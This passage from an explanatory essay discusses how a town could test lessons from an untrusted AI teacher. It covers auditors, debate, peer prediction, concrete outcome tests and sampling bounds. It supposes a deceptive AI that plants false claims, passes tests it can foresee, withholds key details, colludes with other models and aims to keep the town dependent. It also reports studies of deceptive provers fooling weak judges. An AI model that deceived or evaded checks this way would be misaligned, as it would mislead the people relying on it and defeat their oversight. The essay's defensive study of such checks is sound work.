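The study has serious weaknesses. Song is its only author, and it has had no formal peer review. The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output, so nobody can confirm them. Song discarded one run after discovering that 92 percent of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. A program decided which complaints matched a planted error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. The program relied partly on Korean keywords, although 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have missed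 matches in the very reviews that scored worse. The figures support using two different reviewers instead of one reviewer twice, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The town can test its auditor before relying on it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of long worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, law, coding and Lojban. Experts confirmed the correct solutions and marked the errors in the others. A model has to decide whether each solution is sound and, if it isn't, name the error. On hard science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at naming what was wrong. An auditor like that could warn the pupils to distrust a lesson without being able to tell them what to fix.

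The models did worst on flawed arguments that reached the right verdict about a program. The best model identified the real problem in 40.1 percent of these, and human programmers did so in 26.4 percent. A lesson that wrongly blames weak concrete on cement washing out of the mould has a similar flaw. Its rule about adding less water is right, so an auditor that compares rules with the textbook would pass it.

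A correct solution to compare against seems to help. On the science questions, the best unaided model identified the first error in 69 percent of flawed solutions, and o3 did so in 79 percent when it was also given a correct solution. The margins of error overlap, but the town could easily give the auditor its textbooks instead of relying on the model's memory. To test the auditor on concrete, the town's chemist could copy out old chapters, change some figures, delete a few paragraphs and count how many of the changes the auditor finds. A deceptive model might make different kinds of errors from these planted ones, as Recchia and colleagues acknowledge about their own collection.

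### Letting another strong model find the fault

The auditor's job is easier if something else points out the suspicious sentence. In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two strong models argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides between them. The method relies on the hope that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. The town could have the teacher defend its lesson on gravel and a model from another developer attack it. The town needn't trust either model, as long as they aren't working together.

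One round of criticism may be enough to help a weaker model judge a stronger one's work. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had a strong model solve programming and logic problems and argue for its solutions. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

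The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong. The judges in those pairings also checked less once they had a critic to read, and took its disagreement as evidence. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the town can easily tell its auditor to test each criticism and not just report it. Criticisms about gravel are harder to test than criticisms about code. A judge can work through a program with the input that supposedly breaks it, but if a critic claims that the quarry's stone is reactive, the auditor can only look up whether that is plausible. The town could still use the criticism to decide which stone to test.

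People may benefit more from a debate than a small model does. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while questioning a single model that argued for one side didn't help. Accuracy started so low because the researchers arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. Random guessing would get 50 percent, so 57.6 is a modest result.

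Debate didn't significantly improve any of the three small open models that Carro and colleagues tried as judges, and one, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Among larger models, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse. The town's auditor would resemble the small models, so it might be better to let the pupils judge debates and have the auditor check only sources and sums. The pupils should vote separately, because combining people's separate verdicts and giving confident ones more weight raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent in the study, while group discussion after a debate didn't help.

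Another approach is to make the strong model write solutions that a weak one can check. In a *prover-verifier game*, a capable but untrusted prover produces solutions, and a small trusted verifier decides whether to accept them. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues used such games to train models to write solutions that small verifiers could follow. They also trained a "sneaky" prover to write solutions that were wrong but convincing. The town can't retrain its teacher, but it can demand short steps, each with a source or a number attached. As Elasky and colleagues point out, these games are designed to produce reasoning that is easy to follow, which can still lead to a false conclusion.

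Debaters may also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues describe two results from 2026. In work by Wells and colleagues, training with a weaker judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In work by Kenton and colleagues, models trained through debate did less of this kind of exploitation than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. The question is still open.

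Some arguments are too long to check. Suppose the teacher defends a thin bridge deck with a calculation of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. An auditor with time to check 20 steps at random has a 2 percent chance of finding the error. An honest critic may be confident that the deck is too weak and still be unable to find the mistake. Researchers call these *obfuscated arguments*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have designed theoretical forms of debate to deal with them, including one in which a dishonest debater gains nothing from having vastly more computing power than an honest one. A cruder remedy is for the town to reject any argument its auditor can't follow and build the thicker deck, though it will turn down some good designs that way.

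### Scoring answers without judging them

A weak model can also be useful when it can't judge the answers at all. *Peer prediction*, which economists and computer scientists developed for surveys and crowdsourcing, scores each answer by how well it helps predict other people's answers.

In slides for a talk on the method, Qiu and colleagues explain the idea with a puzzle. How many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is 4, though the obvious one is 3. Somebody who knows the answer is 4 can guess that most people will say 3, but people who say 3 won't expect anyone to say 4. A listener who can't do the mathematics can therefore learn who knows more by seeing who can predict the other's answer.

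With language models, the town would proceed as follows:

1. It puts one question to several models, including the teacher, and keeps their answers apart.
2. A small trusted model, called the *expert*, estimates how probable another model's answer is before reading what the teacher wrote.
3. The expert reads the teacher's answer and makes the estimate again.
4. The teacher scores the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
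5. The town repeats this for every pair of models and adds up each model's scores.

If the teacher's answer raises the expert's estimate from 10 to 40 percent, the teacher earns log 4, or about 1.39. If the estimate falls to 5 percent, it loses 0.69. For a model s, with answers written A, other models t and experts j, the total is

score(s) = sum over t and j of [log P_j(A_t given A_s) − log P_j(A_t)]

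The expert needn't know anything about concrete, but it must report its probabilities honestly. The name "expert" is a little misleading, since it can be by far the weakest model involved.

To test the method, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive, then checked whether the scores distinguished the two groups. Ordinary judging, in which a model marks each answer, did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when they were over 100 times the expert's size. The researchers explain that a weak expert relies more on the answers it reads, so honest answers improve its estimates more and misleading ones harm them more than they would for a capable expert, which can mostly work out the answer alone.

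They also tried the scores as a training signal. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers. It regained most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters.

Peer prediction works much less well on a single answer. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 54 to 80 percent of questions, depending on the model. The correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct never rose above 0.19, and it was negative with the largest experts. Ordinary judging by a 7-billion-parameter model reached a correlation of 0.24, though the models it judged were about its own size or smaller. Peer prediction is therefore better suited to deciding which model to distrust, over hundreds of questions, than to deciding which lesson to distrust. Across topics within a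 field, average scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics and physics, hardly at all in the humanities, and negatively in general knowledge. Judging whether a certain gravel is reactive depends more on knowing the fact than on reasoning, so the method may be less reliable for that kind of lesson.

### When does honesty pay?

The mathematical case for peer prediction assumes a *shared prior*, meaning that all the models and the expert start with the same beliefs about how likely each answer is and how one model's answer bears on another's. Under this assumption, Qiu and colleagues show that honest answering is an equilibrium, so no model can expect to score more by changing only its own behaviour. No other equilibrium gives a higher expected score, but others can exist, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that models will settle on the honest one. It also assumes that models want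 high scores, but a teacher can accept a low score if it would rather keep the town dependent on AI.

Models from different developers are unlikely to share a prior exactly. A second theorem allows for differences if the pool of models and experts is large and varied enough, but the required number can be very large. Suppose there are four possible answers, one answer can change the probability of another by a factor of at most 2.7, and the models' starting beliefs also differ by at most that factor. The formula then requires about 240 models and 240 experts for 90 percent confidence that no model can gain more than 0.5 points by lying. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the town's five models.

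Both theorems cover the case where one model deceives and the rest are honest. Qiu and colleagues also tested groups of four in which more than one model deceived. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores penalized a single deceiver but rewarded deception when two or more models deceived. With the 360-million-parameter expert, honest models still scored higher when half the group deceived, but results were mixed when three of the four did. So if one party controls most of the town's models, peer prediction may give deceptive answers the highest scores.

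It also gives little reward to a model with information the others lack. If only one model in five has learned about the alkali-silica reaction, mentioning it may not help that model predict the other four answers, in which case the model gets no reward for the warning. Qiu and colleagues raise this problem in their slides, along with collusion. For both, they suggest a larger and more varied group of models, which they call a heuristic, not a robust solution.

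### How much testing can an auditor save?

Real tests take more resources than an auditor's verdicts, so the town would like to estimate how often the teacher is right from a few tests and many verdicts. This works to a limited extent. Suppose the auditor passes 90 percent of 5,000 claims. The town then tests 100 other claims and finds that 85 are true, although the auditor passed 92 of them. The auditor overestimates the share of true claims by 7 points, so the corrected estimate for the course is 83 percent.

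Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the auditor is right no more often than the teacher, this kind of correction can at most halve the number of tests needed for a given precision, however many verdicts the auditor gives. If the town would have needed 400 tests without an auditor, it would still need at least 200 with this one.

The proof depends on the correlation ρ between the auditor's verdicts and the truth. The best possible correction makes each test worth 1/(1 − ρ²) uncorrected tests. When the auditor is no better than the teacher, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the correction saves at most half the tests, and often fewer. For example, if the teacher is right 90 percent of the time and the auditor correctly judges 85 percent of true claims and 85 percent of false ones, ρ² is about 0.26 and the town still needs about 300 of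 its 400 tests. On two standard sets of questions, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when strong models judged a much weaker one.

The limit is looser where checking is much easier than teaching. An auditor that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the teacher could in principle cut the number of tests by a factor of 20. An auditor this accurate may be realistic for sums and page references, but hardly for advice about gravel.

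A weaker auditor can also rank teachers in the wrong order. Suppose every teacher correctly answers all the yes-or-no questions that the auditor gets right, and some teachers also correctly answer questions that the auditor gets wrong. The auditor marks those extra correct answers as wrong because they differ from its own, so it ranks the best teacher last.

The limit applies to measuring how often the teacher is right. An auditor can save far more testing when the aim is to find particular errors. If 100 of 1,000 claims are false, the auditor that is right 85 percent of the time flags 85 of the false claims and, by mistake, 135 of the true ones. If the town tests those 220 claims, it finds 85 errors, whereas 220 claims picked at random would contain about 22. This assumes that the auditor is as good at spotting dangerous errors as harmless ones. A deceptive teacher would try to make the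 auditor miss the dangerous ones, and if it succeeded, the false claim about gravel would be among the 780 that the auditor passed.

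## What can physical experiments and real outcomes show about a lesson?

Physical experiments and real outcomes can show whether a lesson works under the conditions of the test, whatever any model claims about it. If a course teaches that a beam will carry five tonnes and the beam breaks at three, the lesson is wrong about that beam, even if a panel of models agrees that the beam is sound.

Outcome tests don't rely on the models' knowledge and honesty, which limit how much a panel's agreement or an auditor's approval can be trusted. A crushing machine gives the same reading whichever AI wrote the recipe. But each test covers only certain materials under a certain load for a certain time, and people still have to interpret the result.

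### How to run an outcome test

Suppose the course contains a recipe for floor concrete and claims that it will reach 30 megapascals (MPa, the usual unit of concrete strength) after 28 days. The town could test the claim in five steps:

1. Write down the prediction before anyone mixes anything, including the date of the test, how many samples the pupils will make and what result counts as a failure.
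2. Include a case whose result the town already knows.
3. Make concrete from rival instructions at the same time and with the same materials.
4. Have someone other than the teacher read the results, without knowing which recipe each sample came from.
5. Start with work that the town can afford to get wrong.

A written prediction makes it harder to explain a failure away afterwards, as happened with the sapphire crystal in Glasgow. A written list of equipment checks also stops people from ending their search for errors too early. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes how Einstein and de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron, got the value their theory predicted and stopped looking for errors. Later measurements settled on a different value. Most people look harder for faults after a result they dislike, so the town should list its checks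 in advance and carry out all of them whether the lesson passes or fails.

The teacher should also predict what will happen if the pupils change something, for example by adding a tenth more water to the concrete. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that when people interfere with an object and see the effect they predicted, they have more reason to trust both the instrument and what it shows. His example was staining a cell under a microscope and watching it change colour. If the extra water weakens the concrete by about the predicted amount, the town gains some confidence in both its crushing machine and the lesson.

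The known case is for testing the equipment and the pupils. Physicists try out a new spectrometer, which measures the wavelengths in light, on hydrogen because they already know what pattern it should produce. For its known cases, the town needs a concrete recipe from an old printed textbook that records the strength it reached, and the same recipe spoiled on purpose with far too much water. If the spoiled concrete passes, the test is no use for catching a bad lesson.

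Testing rival instructions, perhaps from another model, alongside the teacher's helps the town allow for stale cement or a cold week, because these affect all the samples alike. The town should draw lots to decide which pupils follow which recipe, or the best bricklayer may end up with the teacher's recipe. If it compares many recipes, it should also retest the winner, because the best of 20 results is partly due to luck. Particle physicists had the same problem in the 1960s. They accepted a bump in a graph as a new particle if chance would produce one that large in a given place only 0.27 percent of the time. They tightened the limit to 0.0064 percent after someone pointed out how many graphs they plotted every year.

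The town's chemist can number the samples, keep the list and have somebody who has never seen the recipes take the readings. The teacher shouldn't choose what to measure, either. The designers of one particle physics experiment originally set it up to record only events that produced a particle called a muon. That design could never have detected weak neutral currents, an effect that later turned out to be important and doesn't produce the muons they were looking for. Similarly, a test that measures only strength can't reveal swelling, however carefully the pupils carry it out.

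The pupils can start with small cylinders, then make paving, a shed floor and a footbridge over a ditch before they attempt a road bridge. This limits the damage from faults that show up quickly, but helps much less with faults that take longer to appear.

### What does concrete show at one day, 28 days and several years?

| Age | Test | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
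| First day | see how far the wet mix sinks when it comes out of a cone, then remove a mould the next morning | a mix that is too stiff or too runny, gaps around the steel, concrete that hasn't set | the final strength, or any slow damage |
| 28 days | crush cylinders and load a spare beam until it breaks | too much water, too little cement, poor packing, concrete that dried out too soon, steel in the wrong place | reactive gravel, rusting steel, most frost damage |
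| Several years | measure and inspect blocks left outdoors | swelling, cracks, rust stains, flaking after frost | damage that takes longer still, or how other gravel would behave |

Testing a beam is worth the effort because the cylinders test only the concrete. A pupil can make excellent concrete and still put the steel near the top of a beam that needs it near the bottom, which cylinder tests will not detect.

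To see why the known case matters so much, suppose the textbook records a strength of 32 MPa for its recipe. The pupils make both recipes and crush them after 28 days:

| Textbook recipe (should reach 32 MPa) | Teacher's recipe (should reach 30 MPa) | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 32 | the teacher's recipe is strong enough with these materials |
| 31 | 19 | the teacher's recipe is at fault |
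| 20 | 19 | the cement, the pupils or the machine are at fault, and the recipe is still untested |
| 20 | 32 | somebody has mixed up the samples, or the old recipe doesn't suit this cement |

Without the textbook recipe, the town couldn't tell the second row from the third. It would either throw out a good lesson or, if the teacher plausibly blamed stale cement, keep a bad one.

The town has to check even the result in the first row again when the materials change. For example, when the quarry workers move to a new rock face, the stone may contain different minerals.

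### Is the lesson wrong, or did the pupils make a mistake?

A failed trial is often ambiguous because an unskilled learner can fail even when the lesson is correct. Experiments rarely work when people first switch them on, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, and the same is surely true of a beginner's first batch of concrete.

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. The laser cost between £500 and £2,000, and somebody who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins had spoken to had built one from written sources alone, although several had tried. The physicists learned from laboratories that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls and people who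 moved between laboratories, and even then their attempts often failed.

One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but the copy didn't work, and they gave up without finding out why. If their instructions had come from an untrusted teacher they were testing, they might easily have concluded that the instructions were false.

The missing detail can be something nobody realizes is important. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes a laser that used a big, heavy capacitor, a part that stores electric charge. Someone who had visited another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the laser's top electrode. With only a circuit diagram, a person would naturally stand it on the bench, which made the connecting lead too long for the laser to work. The diagram was correct,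 but it didn't show that the length of the lead mattered.

Some physicists also held details back. They answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, knowing that the visitors wouldn't think to ask about everything important. One told Collins that he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". An AI teacher could do the same. An outcome test would detect the resulting failure, but not whether the teacher or the pupils had caused it.

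A success can also mislead people about the lesson, because a recipe can work even if some of its steps are pointless. For one version of the laser, the laboratory that supplied the design provided equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British group found this impossibly difficult. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape with templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. One of the laser's developers had four theories of how it operated, all contradicting each other. So if the pupils' concrete works, that doesn't prove that the teacher's explanation is right or that every step is necessary. The pupils can find out which steps matter by leaving them out one at a time on cheap batches.

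Collins studied a few laboratories, and he accepted that somebody could in principle have reinvented the laser without help. Later articles also gave much fuller instructions. The town can also ask its chatbot follow-up questions, which the physicists couldn't do with a journal article. But a pupil who sees nothing odd about a long lead won't mention it to the chatbot.

A failure is stronger evidence against a lesson when pupils would usually succeed with a good one. Suppose, for simplicity, that a bad lesson never works. If beginners succeed with a good lesson only 5 percent of the time, one failure barely changes the odds that the lesson is good, multiplying them by 0.95. If they have practised the textbook recipe until they get it right 90 percent of the time, one failure with the teacher's recipe multiplies the odds by 0.1. Practising a known recipe first therefore makes the town's tests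 far more informative, and it also makes the pupils better builders.

It is easy to blame the wrong thing for a failure even when the test is clear. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* describes an example from late 2023 involving GPT-3.5, a much weaker chatbot than current ones. The chatbot gave a student the right solution, but the automatic test rejected it because of an extra word that the course hadn't yet covered. The chatbot then removed the word. The student copied only the part of the program below where the word had been, saw the same error and told the chatbot that its correction hadn't worked. The student passed the test nine minutes after getting the first good answer. A second student following the same instructions might well have spotted the mistake.

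In the other example, the chatbot told a student that there was nothing to solve. The student decided that the researchers had set an impossible task as a trick, but 62 percent of the participants solved the whole exercise. Seeing a single solution pass the test would have shown the student that the task was possible, which is another reason for the town to make the textbook recipe first. Once the pupils have seen that recipe reach its recorded strength, the teacher can't easily convince them that the machine is broken or the target unrealistic.

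Pupils also need some idea of how many failures are normal. In his sapphire paper, Collins recommended that experimenters report how hard a procedure is. His made-up example is a result that first took 17 months and about 165 runs, and now takes around seven runs. The town can ask the teacher for a similar figure before it starts. If the teacher estimates three batches and the tenth still crumbles, that counts against the lesson. Without such an estimate, a teacher could excuse any number of failures by telling the pupils to keep practising.

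Perseverance can hide how often a method fails, though. The Glasgow physicists learned from their Russian visitor to keep making tiny adjustments for days after they would once have accepted a low reading. That was sensible because they wanted to know how high a reading the crystal could give, and falsely high readings were unlikely. But a town that builds bridges needs a method that works nearly every time. If the pupils make ten batches and one passes, they have shown that the recipe can work, but they should also record the nine failures.

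### What if nobody knows the right result?

Some tests are hard to interpret because nobody knows what result a good test would give. Collins calls this problem the *experimenter's regress*. People need to know whether the experiment was good to tell whether its result is right, but they may have no way to judge the experiment except by whether it gave the right result.

Collins's main example is the early search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space. The physicist Weber claimed to have detected them, but six other experiments found nothing. If the waves were as strong as Weber claimed, the six detectors were faulty, and if they weren't, his was. Collins argued that experimental procedure alone couldn't settle this. According to *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, he thought scientists escape the circle only through an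 agreement from outside the experiment, which their careers and interests help to shape.

The TEA laser never caused this problem. Collins himself wrote that "the circle was readily broken", because a working laser could vaporise concrete and nobody could mistake that for a failure. Most of the town's early tests have similarly clear results, so people can agree that a beam broke even if they disagree about why.

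Allan Franklin, who wrote about the dispute for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks Collins made too much of an unusual case. His main reply is that scientists can *calibrate* an instrument by checking it on a signal they already understand before using it on one they don't. He argues that in most experiments it is clear enough that the known signal is a fair substitute for the unknown one, and that when this is unclear, scientists go to considerable trouble to find out. Weber's critics had also exchanged their data and computer programs and confirmed one another's results.

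Collins answers that choosing a substitute already involves assuming what the real signal is like. Weber did suggest that the real pulses were longer than expected, and that a different method of analysis from his critics' detected them better. Collins's point is fair for a signal that nobody has ever seen, but it is much weaker when there are plenty of known cases to calibrate on, as there usually are in a trade that people practised for a century before they lost it.

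The town will face a mild form of the regress when it tests its gravel for slow cracking. It can't wait 20 years for each answer, so it uses a quick test that keeps small bars in harsh conditions and checks whether they swell. If the bars swell, the teacher can claim that the test was too harsh. A sceptic can object that a test the bars passed was too gentle, with some support from NCHRP's records of mixtures that passed such tests and cracked later.

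Old structures offer a way out. The town can collect stone from quarries whose bridges cracked and from others whose bridges have lasted 50 years, then see whether the quick test tells them apart. Suppose it correctly fails 80 percent of the bad stone and passes 90 percent of the good. If the town thought there was a 20 percent chance that its own gravel was reactive, then after a pass the chance is

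(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04/0.76, or about 5 percent.

That might be good enough for a garden path but not for the only bridge across the river. The calculation is also valid only if the town's gravel resembles the stones in the comparison, which the geologist should check.

A second, different kind of test would help. Hacking pointed out that when several types of microscope show the same pattern of dots in a cell, it would be a preposterous coincidence if each had produced the pattern by mistake. The geologist can look for reactive minerals in a thin slice of the stone while the bars are soaking. The two methods could still miss the same unusual mineral, but they don't share textbooks or training data, so their mistakes should overlap less than those of two language models.

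### What happens when researchers test AI teaching by results?

Researchers can also test a whole course of teaching by measuring what the pupils can do afterwards. The results so far are mixed and depend heavily on what the researchers measured and when.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial of the tutoring model LearnLM with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. When pupils got the first question on a maths topic wrong, the platform gave them either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM with a person checking every message. The pupils then tried the same question again and later moved on to the next topic.

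| Help after a wrong answer | Right on the same question | Right on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human checking | 93.0% | 66.2% |

On the same question, both kinds of tutoring beat the hints by more than 25 points, but on the next topic the advantage was only 4.5 points for human tutors and 10 for LearnLM. Anyone who looked only at the second attempt would have greatly overestimated how much the pupils had learned, because a tutor can lead a pupil almost all the way to one answer without helping them answer a different question.

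The 5.5-point gap between LearnLM and the human tutors is uncertain, as plausible values run from 1.4 points in the human tutors' favour to 12.4 in LearnLM's. The trial also doesn't show how the model would do on its own, because a person checked its messages and it received an explanation of the mistake behind each wrong answer. Google, which developed the model, and Eedi, which runs the platform, carried out the trial themselves. The trial's design is more useful to the town than its result. The town should test its pupils on a job that the lesson didn't cover, such as adapting a floor recipe for a wall in cold weather.

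Practical skill is a tougher test of a lesson. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models make risky laboratory skills easier to acquire. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience to attempt a series of biology tasks. They randomly gave half of them the internet alone and the other half the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no human teacher. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

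Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The completion rate was no higher with the models, even though they had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

With only nine total successes, the trial can't rule out either a substantial benefit or substantial harm. Participants with the models did better on four of the five tasks. The biggest difference, 68.8 versus 55.3 percent, just missed statistical significance. Participants with the models were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues estimated, using a statistical model fitted afterwards, that they were about 1.4 times as likely as the others to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The models may well have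 helped people get started and make progress, even though hardly anyone finished. Newer models might do better.

About 94 percent of participants failed to complete the core tasks, whether or not they used a model, so one failed attempt would reveal little about the teacher. To learn more, Hong and colleagues had to look at the conversations, where they found that the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for one task but frequently recommended the wrong materials for another. The town should keep its pupils' conversations with the teacher for the same reason.

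Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. This may be because videos show a person's hands at work, which would fit Collins's account of tacit knowledge, but the trial didn't test that explanation. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

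In programming, a computer can do the testing. *Compete then Collaborate* (Kim, 2026) compared four models as teachers of coding by running their programs against hidden tests, so no model had to judge another's work. On easy problems, each model solved at least 99 percent once it had a chance to correct its mistakes. On 150 hard problems, Gemini solved 77 percent, Claude and OpenAI's Codex 69 percent each, and Grok 50 percent.

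Even here, some of the failures had nothing to do with the models' ability. Gemini's last 34 answers failed at first because the account had run out of credit. About half of Grok's calls came back empty, and after repeated attempts it still gave no usable program for 41 problems. Kim couldn't tell how many of those problems were too hard for Grok and how many failed for technical reasons. A reader who took the first results at face value would have marked both models down for billing and connection problems.

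The ranking measured how well the models could program, not how well they could teach. To test the teaching, Kim trained a smaller model to imitate correct solutions by three of the four models. Its score fell from 76.7 to 72.7 percent on a standard set of problems, and from 5.9 to 2.9 percent on hard ones. When it instead wrote its own programs and received a reward for passing tests, its score on the hard problems rose from 5.9 to 8.8 percent at best. There were only 68 hard problems, so this was a rise from four solved to six. The experiment is also weak evidence about how people learn, because the pupil was software that could already program, and Kim's paper is a preprint by a single author.

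AI systems have run the town's mixing plant for decades. If the plant makes excellent concrete, the systems evidently know how to do it, but they may not be teaching the pupils the same method. The town should therefore judge the course by concrete that the pupils mixed without the teacher's help.

### What about harm that takes years to appear?

The hardest problem for outcome tests is *delayed failure*, in which a wrong lesson causes harm that appears only after the usual tests have been passed. Cracks from reactive gravel are an example. Until they appeared, the town would see no reason to stop building.

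The damage from a wrong lesson depends on how much the town builds before it finds out the lesson is wrong. If cracks take ten years to appear, a town that builds six bridges a year will have 60 bad ones when the first crack shows, compared with ten if it builds one a year. Building slowly at first is therefore worthwhile even when all the early results are good. Using gravel from two quarries also helps, because one wrong lesson is then less likely to ruin every bridge.

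The town should cast its outdoor test blocks in the first week of the course, because it can't speed up their ageing later. Some blocks should contain the local gravel and others gravel with a known history. If the pupils set metal studs in each block and measure the distance between them every few months, they can detect swelling before any cracks are visible. Blocks in a warm, wet place will probably react sooner than the bridge and so give some warning.

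If a 40-year-old bridge contains stone from the same quarry, the town can drill out a piece and examine it this week instead of waiting decades. This is the nearest thing the town has to a 40-year test, and the teacher had no influence over it if the bridge is older than the AI systems. But the old builders may have used cement with less alkali, in which case the same stone could have lasted well in their bridge and still crack in a new one.

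For some lessons, the obvious test is too dangerous, such as driving a full bus across a bridge to find out whether it is safe. The pupils can instead load a spare beam with sandbags while everyone stands well back, or test a small copy, although a copy can easily make the bridge seem safer than it is. If they build the beam at a tenth of its real size in every direction, its weight falls by a factor of 1,000 but its cross-section by only a factor of 100, so its own weight strains it only a tenth as much. To imitate the real beam, they would have to spread another nine times its own weight along it. Franklin's question about calibration applies here too, because the test is only as good as the match between the substitute and the real thing.

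Lessons about food and medicine can be dangerous to test, and their errors can take time to show. If the teacher explains how to recognise edible mushrooms, a volunteer who eats one and feels well an hour later has proved very little, because death cap poisoning usually takes at least six hours to cause symptoms. The town can compare the lesson with an old printed guide, or show the mushrooms to someone who picked them before the AI systems took over. If it can do neither and has other food, it should not eat the mushrooms.

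## How many tests are enough if the teacher can choose where to fail?

If the teacher knows which claims the town will test, no number of tests is enough, because it can get those right and mislead the town about everything else. If the teacher is honest or can't foresee the tests, the town can work out how many it needs. But even then the tests only put an upper limit on how often the lessons fail, and one failure may be all a dishonest teacher needs.

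### Sixty good samples

Suppose the pupils follow the teacher's recipe for 60 batches, spread at random over their ordinary work, and every batch passes. If each batch had a chance p of failing, the chance that all 60 would pass is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which is 5 percent when p is about 4.9 percent. With any higher failure rate, the town would have seen a failure more than 95 percent of the time, so 4.9 percent is the *95 percent upper bound* on the failure rate. For n trials without a failure, the bound is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

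| Clean random trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Sixty good batches in a row could still come from a recipe that fails about one time in 20, which is too often for a bridge. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a small town may never make that many batches.

The town also has to count failures. One failure in 60 batches raises the bound to 7.7 percent. If the town dismisses that failure as bad luck and restarts the count, it will eventually get 60 passes in a row even with a poor recipe, which is another reason to fix the number of trials beforehand.

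The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the pupils cast ten cylinders from each of six batches. If a mistake in the recipe tends to spoil a whole batch, the 60 cylinders count as only six trials, and the bound is 39 percent.

The town can apply the same reasoning to the claims in a course. If it tests 60 random claims out of 1,000 and all are true, the course could still contain nearly 50 false ones. Random tests are a good way to estimate how reliable a course is overall, but they are a poor way to find a particular lie. If the only false claim is the one about gravel, 60 random tests have a 6 percent chance of including it, and the town would have to test 950 claims to have a 95 percent chance.

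### When the teacher can see the tests coming

The 3/n bound holds even if the teacher is dishonest, provided that the town chooses its tests at random after the teacher has finished writing, because the teacher can't predict which claims will be tested. But if it knows the 60 claims in advance, it can make those true and the other 940 false, and the town will see the same 60 passes. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction in testing whether a model is fair. It analyses test data that only the tester holds separately from test data that the model's maker also knows in advance.

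A teacher can often foresee tests without seeing a list. It may notice that the town always measures strength and never swelling. If the pupils test it with live questions, it may recognise them, perhaps because they arrive 20 at a time and use round numbers. The town can avoid this by picking its tests from answers the teacher has already given to ordinary questions. The town also shouldn't tell the teacher the results, which would reveal which topics it checks. If the teacher revises the course anyway, the town needs to draw new tests, because passing the old ones would only show that the teacher had corrected those claims.

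The bound can fail even with an honest teacher if the tests differ from real use. Suppose the lesson on cold weather is wrong and ruins every batch the pupils mix in frost. If frost affects 2 percent of test batches, there is about a 30 percent chance that all 60 tests pass. A town that does 30 percent of its building in frost will then lose 30 percent of its concrete. If some conditions are up to 15 times as common in use as in the tests, the town has to multiply its bound by 15, which raises it from 4.9 percent to 73 percent. The tests give no bound for conditions that never occurred in them.

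### An exam with too many questions to memorise

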